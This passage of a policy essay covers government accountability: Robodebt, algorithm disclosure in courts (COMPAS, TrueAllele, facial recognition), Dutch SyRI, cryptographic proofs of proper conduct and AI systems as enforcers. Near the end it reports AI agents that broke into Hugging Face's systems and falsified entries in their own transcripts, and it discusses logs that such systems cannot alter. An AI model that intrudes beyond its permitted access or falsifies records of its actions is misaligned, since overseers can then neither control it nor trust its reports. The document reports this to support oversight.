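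To establish all this, the commission questioned 115 witnesses and compelled the government to hand over more than 958,000 documents. Citizens who only scanned the news could not have found this out, and an ordinary complainant could not have forced the government to answer.

Officials faced few consequences for the scheme. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for social services when it began, became prime minister in 2018, and his coalition won the 2019 election while the government was still issuing the debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to, partly by omitting the 2014 advice. The commission referred nobody for prosecution and cleared Morrison of corruption because officials had given him misleading advice.

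### A register nobody can read

Governments could publish every decision with its reasons. The European Union requires something like this of online platforms under the Digital Services Act. A platform that removes or restricts a user's post must generally tell the user why, and all but the smallest platforms must also send a copy of the reasons to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database covers companies such as TikTok and Facebook, not officials, but it shows what can happen when an enforcer publishes its decisions one by one.

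Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed the 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 490 years to read them all.

Researchers are the main users of the database, and they search it by computer for patterns. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, studied 156 million entries from two months. They found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter, and that automated systems made most decisions, although X claimed to use none. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. Rishabh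 Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, concluded that the database left platforms wide discretion over what to disclose.

Nobody could have made these useful findings by reading a few entries. Comparing a company's records with its other public statements is a good way to catch it misreporting, and the same method would work on a police force. Software that reads such records for ordinary people may also reduce the effort of becoming informed, which worried Downs. But the entries leave out the post itself, partly to protect privacy. A researcher can count how often a platform removed posts for hate speech, but she cannot tell whether any one of them was hateful. The user who wrote the post can tell, and she is also the person with a reason to complain.

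## Disclosure of algorithms used in enforcement

To complain effectively about a decision, a person needs some idea of how the government reached it. People struggled to do this under Robodebt, even though the method was to divide annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly figure. It is harder when a program scores people on dozens of facts and the agency or its supplier refuses to explain how.

Critics often ask governments to "open the algorithm", which could mean disclosing any of at least seven things about a program. Each helps outsiders find a different kind of fault.

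| What the agency discloses | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|
| The program's existence | An agency using a tool that no law permits, or that nobody has debated |
| Its purpose | A tool that has drifted, such as a border-screening program that now picks people for tax audits |
| The data it uses | Facts that are out of date, or that the agency may not lawfully use |
| The source code, meaning the instructions that programmers wrote | Programming errors, and rules that differ from the law |
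| The trained model, meaning the numbers that a machine-learning program has worked out from past cases | How much each fact really counts, which she can test by feeding in invented people |
| Error rates | How often the program is wrong, and about whom |
| The reasons in one case | A mistake about one person, who is the likeliest to notice it |

Disclosing the source code of a machine-learning program may reveal little, because the code mostly sets out how the computer learns from examples. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own earlier admissions as the examples. The program discriminated against women and people with immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff had done so earlier. Error-free code can still produce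 a discriminatory model, so an outsider needs the training data or the results to detect the problem.

Most people could not read an algorithm's code if it were disclosed. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) complain in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that disclosure about AI usually consists of technical material that the public finds hard to understand and cannot act on. This is a smaller problem for disclosing code than for explaining a decision in an individual case. One competent reader who is free to publish can tell everyone about a programming error, but a person who has lost her benefit needs an explanation she can follow herself.

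### A prison sentence and a secret formula

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts whether people will offend again. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, but the judge cited them among his reasons for refusing probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

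Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, reasoning that he had seen the same report as the sentencing judge and could check the 21 answers it listed about his past, such as his 12 earlier arrests.

Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but not how much weight the program gave them. His expert witness pointed out that the sentencing judge did not even know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

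The ruling did change how judges may use the scores. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community, and any report that includes one must carry four warnings:

1. The company has kept its method secret.
2. Nobody has yet checked the program against Wisconsin's population.
3. Some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
4. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.

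These warnings tell a judge to discount the score but not by how much. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Outsiders learned more about COMPAS from its results. The news organisation ProPublica analysed data on about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as likely to reoffend far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed this, saying that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

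Both claims can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend, and the program flags 500 people, 300 of whom reoffend. In the second, 200 will reoffend, and it flags 200 people, 120 of whom reoffend. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, which is the company's defence. But the program flags 40% of the people in the first group who will not reoffend (200 of 500), and only 10% of those in the second (80 of 800). People can argue about which measure matters more in sentencing without seeing the formula.

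### New Jersey opens the code

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby. Some of the DNA from the guns and a ski mask was too sparse or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better the data fit the suspect than an unrelated person. It linked Pickett to one of the guns.

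In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the defence asked for the source code before cross-examining the company's co-founder, and the trial judge refused because the code was a trade secret. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and gave defence experts access to the code, bug reports and record of changes under a confidentiality order. A defendant must first show a particular need, and judges should consider how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it and how to protect the company.

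The appeals judges were persuaded partly by earlier reviews that had found faults in forensic software. Experts who examined the code of a breathalyser used in New Jersey found significant errors. In 2017 a review of New York City's own DNA program, used in thousands of prosecutions, found that it did not work as intended. STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, had coding errors that produced misleading results. These faults existed even though the companies and laboratories behind the programs had presumably tested them.

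In the next case, police investigating the armed robbery of a New Jersey phone shop in 2019 charged Francisco Arteaga after facial recognition software matched his mugshot with grainy footage of the robber. Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that the police had little other evidence. Prosecutors would not disclose how the software worked, and a trial judge sided with them. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that order in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Suspect Nabbed by Facial Recognition Wins Right to Inspect Tech*, the state had to hand over the design data, source code and algorithms because Arteaga might use them to contest two eyewitness identifications.

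Software that searches a million mugshots returns the faces that look most like the robber. If even one person in 100,000 looks enough like him to fool a witness, the collection contains about ten such people, and the software is good at finding them. When a witness then picks out the suspect, her identification is weaker evidence than it seems.

In 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted a narrower rule. Prosecutors had charged Tybear Miles after police used facial recognition while investigating a shooting. According to *State v. Tybear Miles*, his lawyers asked for the same thirteen items that Arteaga had won, including the source code. The State argued in its *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion* that the software was irrelevant, because an informant had named Miles independently and other people had recognised him in footage without seeing any photograph the software produced. The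 defence stressed in its *Respondent's Supplemental Brief* that the informant had confirmed the identification from a mugshot that police retrieved after the software's match.

The court ruled unanimously that police must disclose their use of facial recognition to the defence, but it excluded the source code, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*. This is a sensible minimum, since defendants cannot ask about a search they don't know happened. The ruling can also be reconciled with Pickett's case, because there the program's output was itself the evidence. In a case like Miles's, the other faces the software returned would probably help the defence more than its code.

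### SyRI and the childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch government used a program called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. Agencies could combine 17 categories of data about the residents of a neighbourhood, from housing to debts, and the program picked out people worth investigating. Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

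In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges noted that without the model they could not check the government's account of what SyRI did. The law also did not require agencies to inform the people the program flagged. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal, but it never had to publish the model. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call Super SyRI.

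In the childcare-benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded back the full benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a program that learned from past cases scored applications for risk, and having a nationality other than Dutch raised the score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. Parents who asked for their files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

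Journalists, a lawyer for some of the parents and two members of parliament exposed the scandal, and a parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in January 2021. That year the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful use of nationality data.

A published list of the data that program used would have been enough for any lawyer to object to its use of nationality, even without the source code. But the program was only part of the cause. Officials and judges had also interpreted the law as requiring full repayment, and that harsh interpretation was public.

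### BOSCO

Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Although this is a matter of eligibility rather than enforcement, the dispute over BOSCO led to one of the strongest rulings for disclosure. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount and asked for its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts upheld the refusal before the ruling for disclosure.

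In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It held that citizens have a strong interest in checking programs that determine their rights, and that neither of the government's grounds for refusing outweighed that interest. One ground was that attackers would look for weaknesses in published code. That is a reason to remove passwords and similar details before release, and many secure systems run on code that anyone can read.

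The ruling on BOSCO, the program that checks eligibility for Spain's electricity discount, may not extend to fraud detection. The conditions for the discount were already in a published law, so people could only learn from the code whether the program followed them. Spain's transparency law also lets agencies withhold information to protect inspections and investigations, which had little bearing on BOSCO.

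### Trade secrets

A company that has spent years on a program has a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from copying it, and it might refuse to sell to the police if every defendant could publish its code. The judges in Pickett's case answered that trade secret law protects companies from competitors and was never meant to hide relevant information from people on trial. A protective order can keep the code from rivals while letting the defence examine it. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, the judges wanted the order to have "teeth", and mentioned suspended licences, disciplinary action and criminal contempt as penalties.

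Protective orders are a form of proxy publicity and have its usual weakness, since an expert who finds an error may be unable to warn other defendants, and the public learns little beyond the result of one case. The review of New York's DNA program mattered so much because a federal judge unsealed the code.

Trade secrecy can also keep information from the officials who use an algorithm. South Wales Police used live facial recognition without checking whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, because the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England held that the company's commercial interests did not excuse the police from their own legal duty to find out.

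The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in February 2025, in a dispute over a private credit score that had led to an Austrian customer being refused a mobile phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The same regulation covers most public agencies, though police investigating crimes follow a separate law.

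The simplest remedy is for a government to make disclosure a condition of buying the software, before any lawsuit arises. A company that finds this unacceptable can sell to someone else.

### When gaming is compliance

The Dutch government's fear that people would change their behaviour is the more serious defence of secrecy. That fear is sometimes justified, depending on what the program looks at.

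| What the program looks at | Example | What people do if they know |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct that the law regulates | Income that a claimant has not declared | Declare it, which is compliance |
| A sign that often goes with the conduct | Very low water use at a claimant's address, suggesting that he lives elsewhere | The cheat leaves a tap running, which is gaming |
| A threshold for attention | Tax deductions above 40% of income | The cheat claims 39%, so he cheats less, and an honest person may claim less than he is owed |
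| A fixed trait | Nationality | Nothing, because they cannot change it |

The risk of cheating doesn't justify secrecy about the first and last rows. If people who learn the rule start doing what the law requires, the agency has achieved its aim. If they can't alter the trait, publishing it doesn't help cheats, and an agency that still wants to hide it is probably worried about the public's judgement.

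The water-use rule is a harder case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 claimants live elsewhere and that 60 of them use very little water. Another 297 of the 9,900 honest claimants also use very little, perhaps because they travel or have a faulty meter. The agency writes to all 357, and 17% of them are cheats. If it published the rule and half of the 60 ran a tap to avoid being flagged, it would fail to catch 30 cheats. But if it keeps the rule secret, 297 honest people have to answer an accusation without knowing what prompted it.

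The agency can reduce both drawbacks. It can keep the rule secret but tell each person it writes to that low water use prompted the letter, so that she can send in her train tickets or a plumber's bill to explain it. Some recipients will tell their friends, so the rule will not stay secret forever. The agency should therefore check some claimants at random, so that running a tap doesn't guarantee avoiding a check. It can publish old indicators once it has replaced them. A court or an inspector should see the current ones, since otherwise the agency could secretly keep using nationality as an indicator alongside water use.

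### What public registers show

Bentham wanted officials to keep standard registers that outsiders could inspect. Some governments now publish registers of the programs they use, but few have to. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of 135 countries require disclosure of government algorithms, the lowest figure for any kind of policy it measured, while 58% have some framework on AI transparency in general. It also found credible evidence in 35 countries that the government had used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights, and more than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The index counts rules and official initiatives up to September 2025 and does not test whether what governments disclose is complete.

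Adams and colleagues present Canada, Colombia and the Netherlands as good examples. A 2025 Colombian directive requires agencies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer, and provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. Canada has required impact assessments for automated decisions since 2019 and opened a register of federal AI systems in November 2025.

The Canadian register has the virtue of existing, and researchers have been able to study all of it. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed its 409 entries:

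- They came from 42 organisations, out of more than 200 in the federal government.
- In 86.3% of the entries, the intended users were the government's own staff.
- Almost a quarter of the entries did not say what data the system used.
- Many entries mentioned no risk of error at all, and few systems had a published impact assessment.

The entries mostly give a system's existence and purpose, the first two items in the list of seven. That may be enough for a chatbot that summarises documents, but the register also includes a border agency tool that uses 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods. The register contains almost nothing about how officers respond to a flag, so a traveller they stop repeatedly cannot tell whether the tool is the cause.

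A register's coverage also depends on what officials count as AI. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications so that officers can decide them faster. Lawyers blame it for generic refusals. The department says Chinook is a spreadsheet tool and makes no decisions, and the register does not list it under that name. In 2023 a Canadian federal judge rejected a challenge based on Chinook, accepting that an officer had made the decision. A register of all tools that affect decisions, whatever the technology, would leave less room for the department's argument.

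The department published an impact assessment for a separate program that sorts visitor visa applications. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared that assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The program has real safeguards, since it can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, and officers make every refusal without seeing its analysis. The model is a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that people can follow, and the department kept it partly for that reason when reviewers suggested trying more complex models.

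Applicants cannot see the decision tree. The assessment gives little information about which facts it uses, and only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk require a long answer. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights as little or none. On Reddit, applicants tried to work out how much money they should show in the bank and whether an American visa would speed things up. One said a friend was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover for insufficient finances, though he had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for it.

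People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and their posts cannot establish that the program caused any refusal. An officer sent the friend's letter, so publishing the decision tree might not have helped him. A sentence stating how much money the officer expected would have helped, and it would not have let anyone cheat, because an applicant who shows enough money meets the requirement.

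## Proving proper conduct without revealing secrets

The rule that flags benefit claimants for very low water use loses much of its value if cheats learn it, whereas the amount of money a visa officer expects to see can be published without the same loss. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) warn that regulators run this risk when they disclose their algorithmic tools.

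A judge could read the rule on the claimants' behalf, but they would have to trust the judge. With cryptography, the agency can instead prove to anyone that it applied one fixed rule to everybody, while keeping the rule secret.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces standards, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. As a check on officials, this means letting an outsider verify a chosen fact about their conduct and learn nothing else. The idea is older than computers. A secret ballot reveals the total without revealing anybody's vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

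It is hard to prove proper conduct without revealing secrets because disclosing one fact usually discloses others. A barman who checks a customer's age on her driving licence also sees her other details and can copy them. A trusted third party could check the licence for him, but then somebody has to watch the third party. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, and proxy publicity has the same problem.

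They divide structured transparency into five components:

| Component | What it means | In the water-use check |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information that they cannot see | The agency learns which claimants fall below the threshold without seeing everyone's readings |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the private information behind it | The agency publishes totals only for large districts, so nobody can tell which house on a small street got a letter |
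| Input verification | The recipient can tell where the information came from | The water company signs each reading digitally, so a clerk cannot invent one |
| Output verification | An outsider can check the processing | A claimant can check that the rule really produced the result in her letter |
| Flow governance | The people with a stake in the information control how others use it | The rule changes only if the agency, a court and a claimants' group all approve |

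Output privacy is the weak point here. If claimants compare their letters and learn that everybody who used less than 20 cubic metres got a letter and nobody else did, they have found the threshold. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because the pattern of decisions reveals the rule.

### Sealed envelopes

A cryptographic commitment lets an agency publicly commit to a rule while keeping its text secret. The usual method is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Once the agency publishes the fingerprint of its rule, it cannot later pass off a different rule as the original.

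A fingerprint alone would not hide a short rule, because an outsider could compute the fingerprints of "below 1 cubic metre", "below 2" and so on until one matched. The agency therefore adds a long random number to the rule before computing the fingerprint. When it discloses the rule, it also releases the number, so that anybody can repeat the calculation.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the idea in the 1980s. An honest prover must always be able to convince the checker, and a liar must almost never succeed. Physicists have built something close to this for inspecting nuclear weapons.

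### Checking a warhead without looking inside

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. The inspector wants to be sure the other side is not handing over dummies, but any image detailed enough to confirm this would also show him how to build a bomb.

*ZKPs* (2020) describes a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine while keeping its design secret. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The country that owns them exposes two films with the negative image of the warhead and seals each film in a box. The inspector puts one box behind each object and sends radiation through both. The new image adds to the negative, so if the object matches the reference, its film comes out plain grey and he learns nothing about the design.

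The owner could try to cheat by preparing one film to match the real warhead and the other to match a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which box goes behind which object after the owner has sealed the boxes. Half the time, the films will be behind the wrong objects and will show a pattern. If the inspector and owner repeat the test ten times with fresh films, the chance that the cheating goes undetected is about one in a thousand.

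The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed the protocol. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of it. The experiment used neutrons and non-electronic detectors so that no instrument recorded the objects' secrets. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a related method that also compares the isotopes in the two objects. This method reveals slightly more, because an inspector could work out the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter that disguises it.

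### An agency proves that it followed its rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check automated decisions by governments. The paper argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Experts can misread code. There is a contest for writing programs that misbehave but look innocent to other programmers, and back doors have gone unnoticed for years in security products that experts had reviewed. Published code also doesn't show that the agency ran that code in a particular case. Some American voting machines, for example, have run uncertified software updates. The paper argues that disclosure is often unnecessary because an agency can keep a program secret and still prove the relevant facts about it.

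The word "often" matters because reviewers found the faults in New York's DNA program by examining it. A proof that the laboratory had used the same program every time would not have revealed them.

Applied to the water-use rule, with an invented threshold, their method would go like this:

1. In January the agency announces that it will use a sealed rule to decide which claimants to question. The rule is to write to everyone whose home used less than 20 cubic metres of water last year. The agency adds a random number and publishes the fingerprint, A, in the official gazette.
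2. In March the water company sends a signed reading of 14 for one claimant's flat. The agency commits to the reading, which gives fingerprint B.
3. The program applies the rule to the reading. Since 14 is less than 20, the result is to write to her, and the agency commits to that result as fingerprint C.
4. The agency computes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a rule, a reading and a result that match A, B and C, and that the rule gives that result for that reading.
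5. The agency sends the claimant the proof, along with the random numbers that open B and C. She can see that it used a reading of 14, but she cannot open A.
6. A program on her phone, which a charity might supply, checks the proof against the fingerprint in the gazette.
7. If she sues, a judge can order the agency to open A and can decide whether the rule is lawful.

The claimant now knows that the agency applied the January rule to her reading, and that every other claimant's proof refers to the same rule. If she had used 60 cubic metres, an official with a grudge could not have produced a valid proof for her letter. The agency also could not replace the rule with a more respectable one before the judge saw it.

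An official could still protect his cousin by never running the cousin's case, so the agency would have to publish a proof for every claimant, including those it leaves alone. He could also write a rule that targets someone he dislikes before sealing it. Kroll and colleagues point out that an audit rule could single out one person by giving extra weight to a particular combination of postcode, sex and birth month.

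The agency can guard against some of this by proving facts about the rule itself. For example, the program could decide each case twice, changing the person's nationality the second time, and the proof could show that the results match. The Dutch tax authority could not have produced this proof for every childcare claim it scored, because its program raised the score of parents with a foreign nationality.

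Random selection needs extra care, because an official can run a random program again and again until he likes the result. Kroll and colleagues cite the American diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Some applicants suspect that the government fixes it, and winners may suffer reprisals from people who take them for American collaborators. Publishing the software would not prove the draw was fair, because it drew new random numbers on every run and nobody could repeat the draw. Publishing the list of applicants would expose them to reprisals.

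A department can make a lottery verifiable by computing all its random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. The department first commits to its software, the applications and a secret number of its own. Independent organisations then supply another number, and the program combines the two numbers into the seed. Neither side can steer the draw, and the department can prove that it chose the announced winners by running the sealed software on the sealed applications.

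### Secret surveillance orders

American judges can order technology companies to give the police data about their users. They usually seal the order, and often forbid the company to tell the user, so that suspects don't find out. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. According to Stephen Smith, a federal judge who handled such orders, courts often forget to unseal them. People under surveillance don't know there is an order to appeal, and companies would rather comply than pay for a lawsuit.

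In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) describe a system that lets the public check how judges, police and companies handle sealed orders for data. All three post to a public log, where entries can be added but not changed. When a judge signs an order, she posts a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes its contents without revealing them. She also posts the date the seal expires, so that the public can remind her when it comes. When the police ask a company for data, they post a commitment to the request and a proof that it names the same account as a judge's order. The company posts a similar proof about the data it hands over. If revealing which order the police relied on would tip someone off, they can prove that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without saying which.

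Even in 2018, the proofs took little storage or computing time. Each was 287 bytes, about the size of two text messages. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Checking one took a few thousandths of a second, or about a third of a second when the proof hid the order among 1,000 others.

The judges can also publish totals without revealing their own figures to one another. Suppose one judge has signed 7 orders and another has signed 5. The first splits her 7 into three random-looking numbers (40, −12 and −21) and sends one to each of three appeal courts. The second splits 5 into −30, 18 and 17 and does the same. Each court adds the two numbers it received, and the results, 10, 6 and −4, sum to 12. No court can work out either judge's figure from the numbers it received. Frankle and colleagues use twelve appeal courts, and in their simulation computing a total for 1,000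 judges took under 20 seconds.

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in. Under the system Frankle and colleagues propose, she could not have proved that her requests matched a real order, but she could have posted nothing and hoped the company would not check the log. The system relies on companies and police to report each other, and Frankle and colleagues admit that it fails if the two collude. Telephone companies cooperated when the NSA tapped calls without court orders after 2001, and presumably none of them would have posted anything.

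Judge Smith called the system a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would embrace it, according to MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where the system's developers worked.

### Proofs about machine-learning models

Proving things about a rule with one threshold takes little computation. A language model is harder because it performs billions of multiplications to produce an answer, and a proof has to cover them all. *NanoZK* (Wang 2026) describes a system that proves a provider ran the model it advertised, without showing the checker the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This would help a court that had approved one model and suspected an agency of using a cheaper one. Wang splits the proof into one piece for each layer of the network and links the pieces with commitments.

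*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a way to prove how well a sealed model scores on an auditor's test. The auditor chooses the kind of test, the developer commits to the model, and the auditor then reveals the test cases, so the developer cannot train the model on them beforehand. The auditor could, for instance, compare the model's errors on two groups of people. Liang and colleagues test the finished model because proving how it was trained takes far more computation. For one modest image-recognition network, an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each of the many training steps.

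The table includes an older system, zkLLM, whose performance *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports:

| System | What it proves | Size of the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's NanoZK | This model gave this answer | 124 million weights | About 14 minutes |
| zkLLM | This model gave this answer | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT | This model got this score on the auditor's data | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes |

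The proving times are not strictly comparable, because Wang's is projected from smaller networks and zkLLMPoT's covers only the main operations. Checking a proof is much quicker, taking 2.4 seconds for zkLLM and under half a second for zkLLMPoT. The proofs are also small, at about 83 kilobytes for Wang's system and 183 for zkLLM. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* creates proofs in milliseconds, but they are about 3.4 megabytes and contain some of the model's weights.

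At zkLLM's speed, an agency that made a million decisions a year would need about 12 years on one machine to prove a single year's decisions. It could instead commit to every decision and then prove only the 1% that an outsider chose afterwards, which would take about 45 days. Like a random audit of officials' files, this would catch an agency that often used the wrong model but would probably miss a single improper decision.

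Secure hardware is quicker, and Wang leaves live conversation to it and similar methods. A chip runs the program in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In 2018, and again in 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's version. An attacker with those keys could forge such statements.

### What a valid proof leaves open

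An agency can follow an unlawful rule perfectly. Under Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, the welfare department could have proved that it had averaged everyone's income correctly, and ministers could have cited the proofs to defend the department. Kroll and colleagues accept that proving a procedure was followed consistently does not make it good policy.

Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, suggest using cryptography to hold officials to laws that the public may not read. If the NSA had used such a system while collecting telephone records under Section 215, it could have proved that it took only what the surveillance court allowed, but the public would still not have known that the court allowed nearly everything. A published cryptographic commitment would at least have revealed that a secret interpretation existed.

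A proof can also be valid when the information behind it is false. If a claimant's meter is broken, the agency can prove that it applied its rule correctly to a reading of 4. She can catch this error because she can open her own reading, but someone who does not know what an officer wrote about him has no way to check it. In the visa lottery, officials could enter invented applicants and give their places to friends, and Kroll and colleagues say that preventing this takes further methods borrowed from secure voting. In the warhead test, a dummy passes if the reference warhead is a matching dummy, so both countries have to guard the reference together.

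Someone also has to choose what gets proved. Trask and colleagues warn that an ideal flow of information always raises the question "ideal for whom?" In Frankle and colleagues' system, the courts decide which statistics to publish. The owner of a risk-scoring program like COMPAS could, without lying, prove that its warnings were right equally often for two groups and refuse to prove what share of the harmless people in each group were flagged.

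Letting outsiders choose the questions is better, but the agency has a legitimate reason to limit them. Someone who could ask about unlimited invented claimants could find a secret threshold between 0 and 100 in seven questions, by asking about a score of 50, then 25 or 75, and halving the range each time. So the agency or a court has to ration the questions, and can use that power to refuse awkward ones. Proofs also don't help against deep secrets.

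Most citizens cannot check the mathematics and have to trust people who can. Governments have abused this trust. Kroll and colleagues recall that in 2007 the American standards agency published a method of generating random numbers that cryptographers already knew could contain a back door, and that the NSA very likely used it to create one. The proofs in Frankle and colleagues' system also depend on a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could make false statements pass as proven. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several trusted institutions carry out the setup together, which is safe if at least one destroys its part of the numbers. Wang's method does not require a secret setup.

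Even so, this trust is better than the kind secret oversight requires, because any competent cryptographer can examine a published proof system and announce a flaw in it without a security clearance.

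## AI systems as enforcers

A cryptographic proof can show that an agency ran the same secret program on everyone, but a person whose bank account the program froze will also want to know why it did so and who is responsible. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, counts 3,611 uses of AI that US federal agencies have reported, 445 of them "high-impact", during two years when the government was also cutting its expert staff.

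Many of these uses do not involve enforcement, so an imaginary case makes the five steps easier to follow. A tax authority replaces its 10,000 inspectors with an AI system, run by fifty staff, that chooses which returns to audit, decides the outcomes and imposes the penalties. The minister in charge would like it to target opposition donors.

### Records of what the system did

An inspector writes his own account of an audit and can leave out whatever would embarrass him. An AI system runs on computers that can store everything it received and did, including every instruction it was given. If outsiders can see those records, the probability that an unlawful audit comes to light could be close to 1. Orders also leave more traces. American immigration supervisors used word of mouth to pass on their secret rule about entering homes. A minister who wanted to redirect an AI tax system could give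 an engineer a spoken order, but the engineer would then have to change the system, and that change can be recorded.

This advantage depends on the accuracy of the records. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, which record step by step what an agent wrote and did. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained entries that an agent had falsified, so that the transcript showed a different action from the one the agent had taken.

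All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. By tracing randomly chosen messages back to their senders, the investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on their shared message board. That is enough to reconstruct the main events but could easily miss one improper act. A tax authority should therefore keep its log where the AI system cannot alter it, and someone outside the authority should hold a copy.

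### Fewer people who could leak

If the authority keeps the log secret, the public has to rely on leaks. With the survival formula from the section on leaks, and Grimes's lowest and highest estimates of how readily insiders talk, the minister's instruction would have these chances of staying secret for ten years:

| Who knows about it | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inspectors | 66% | practically zero |
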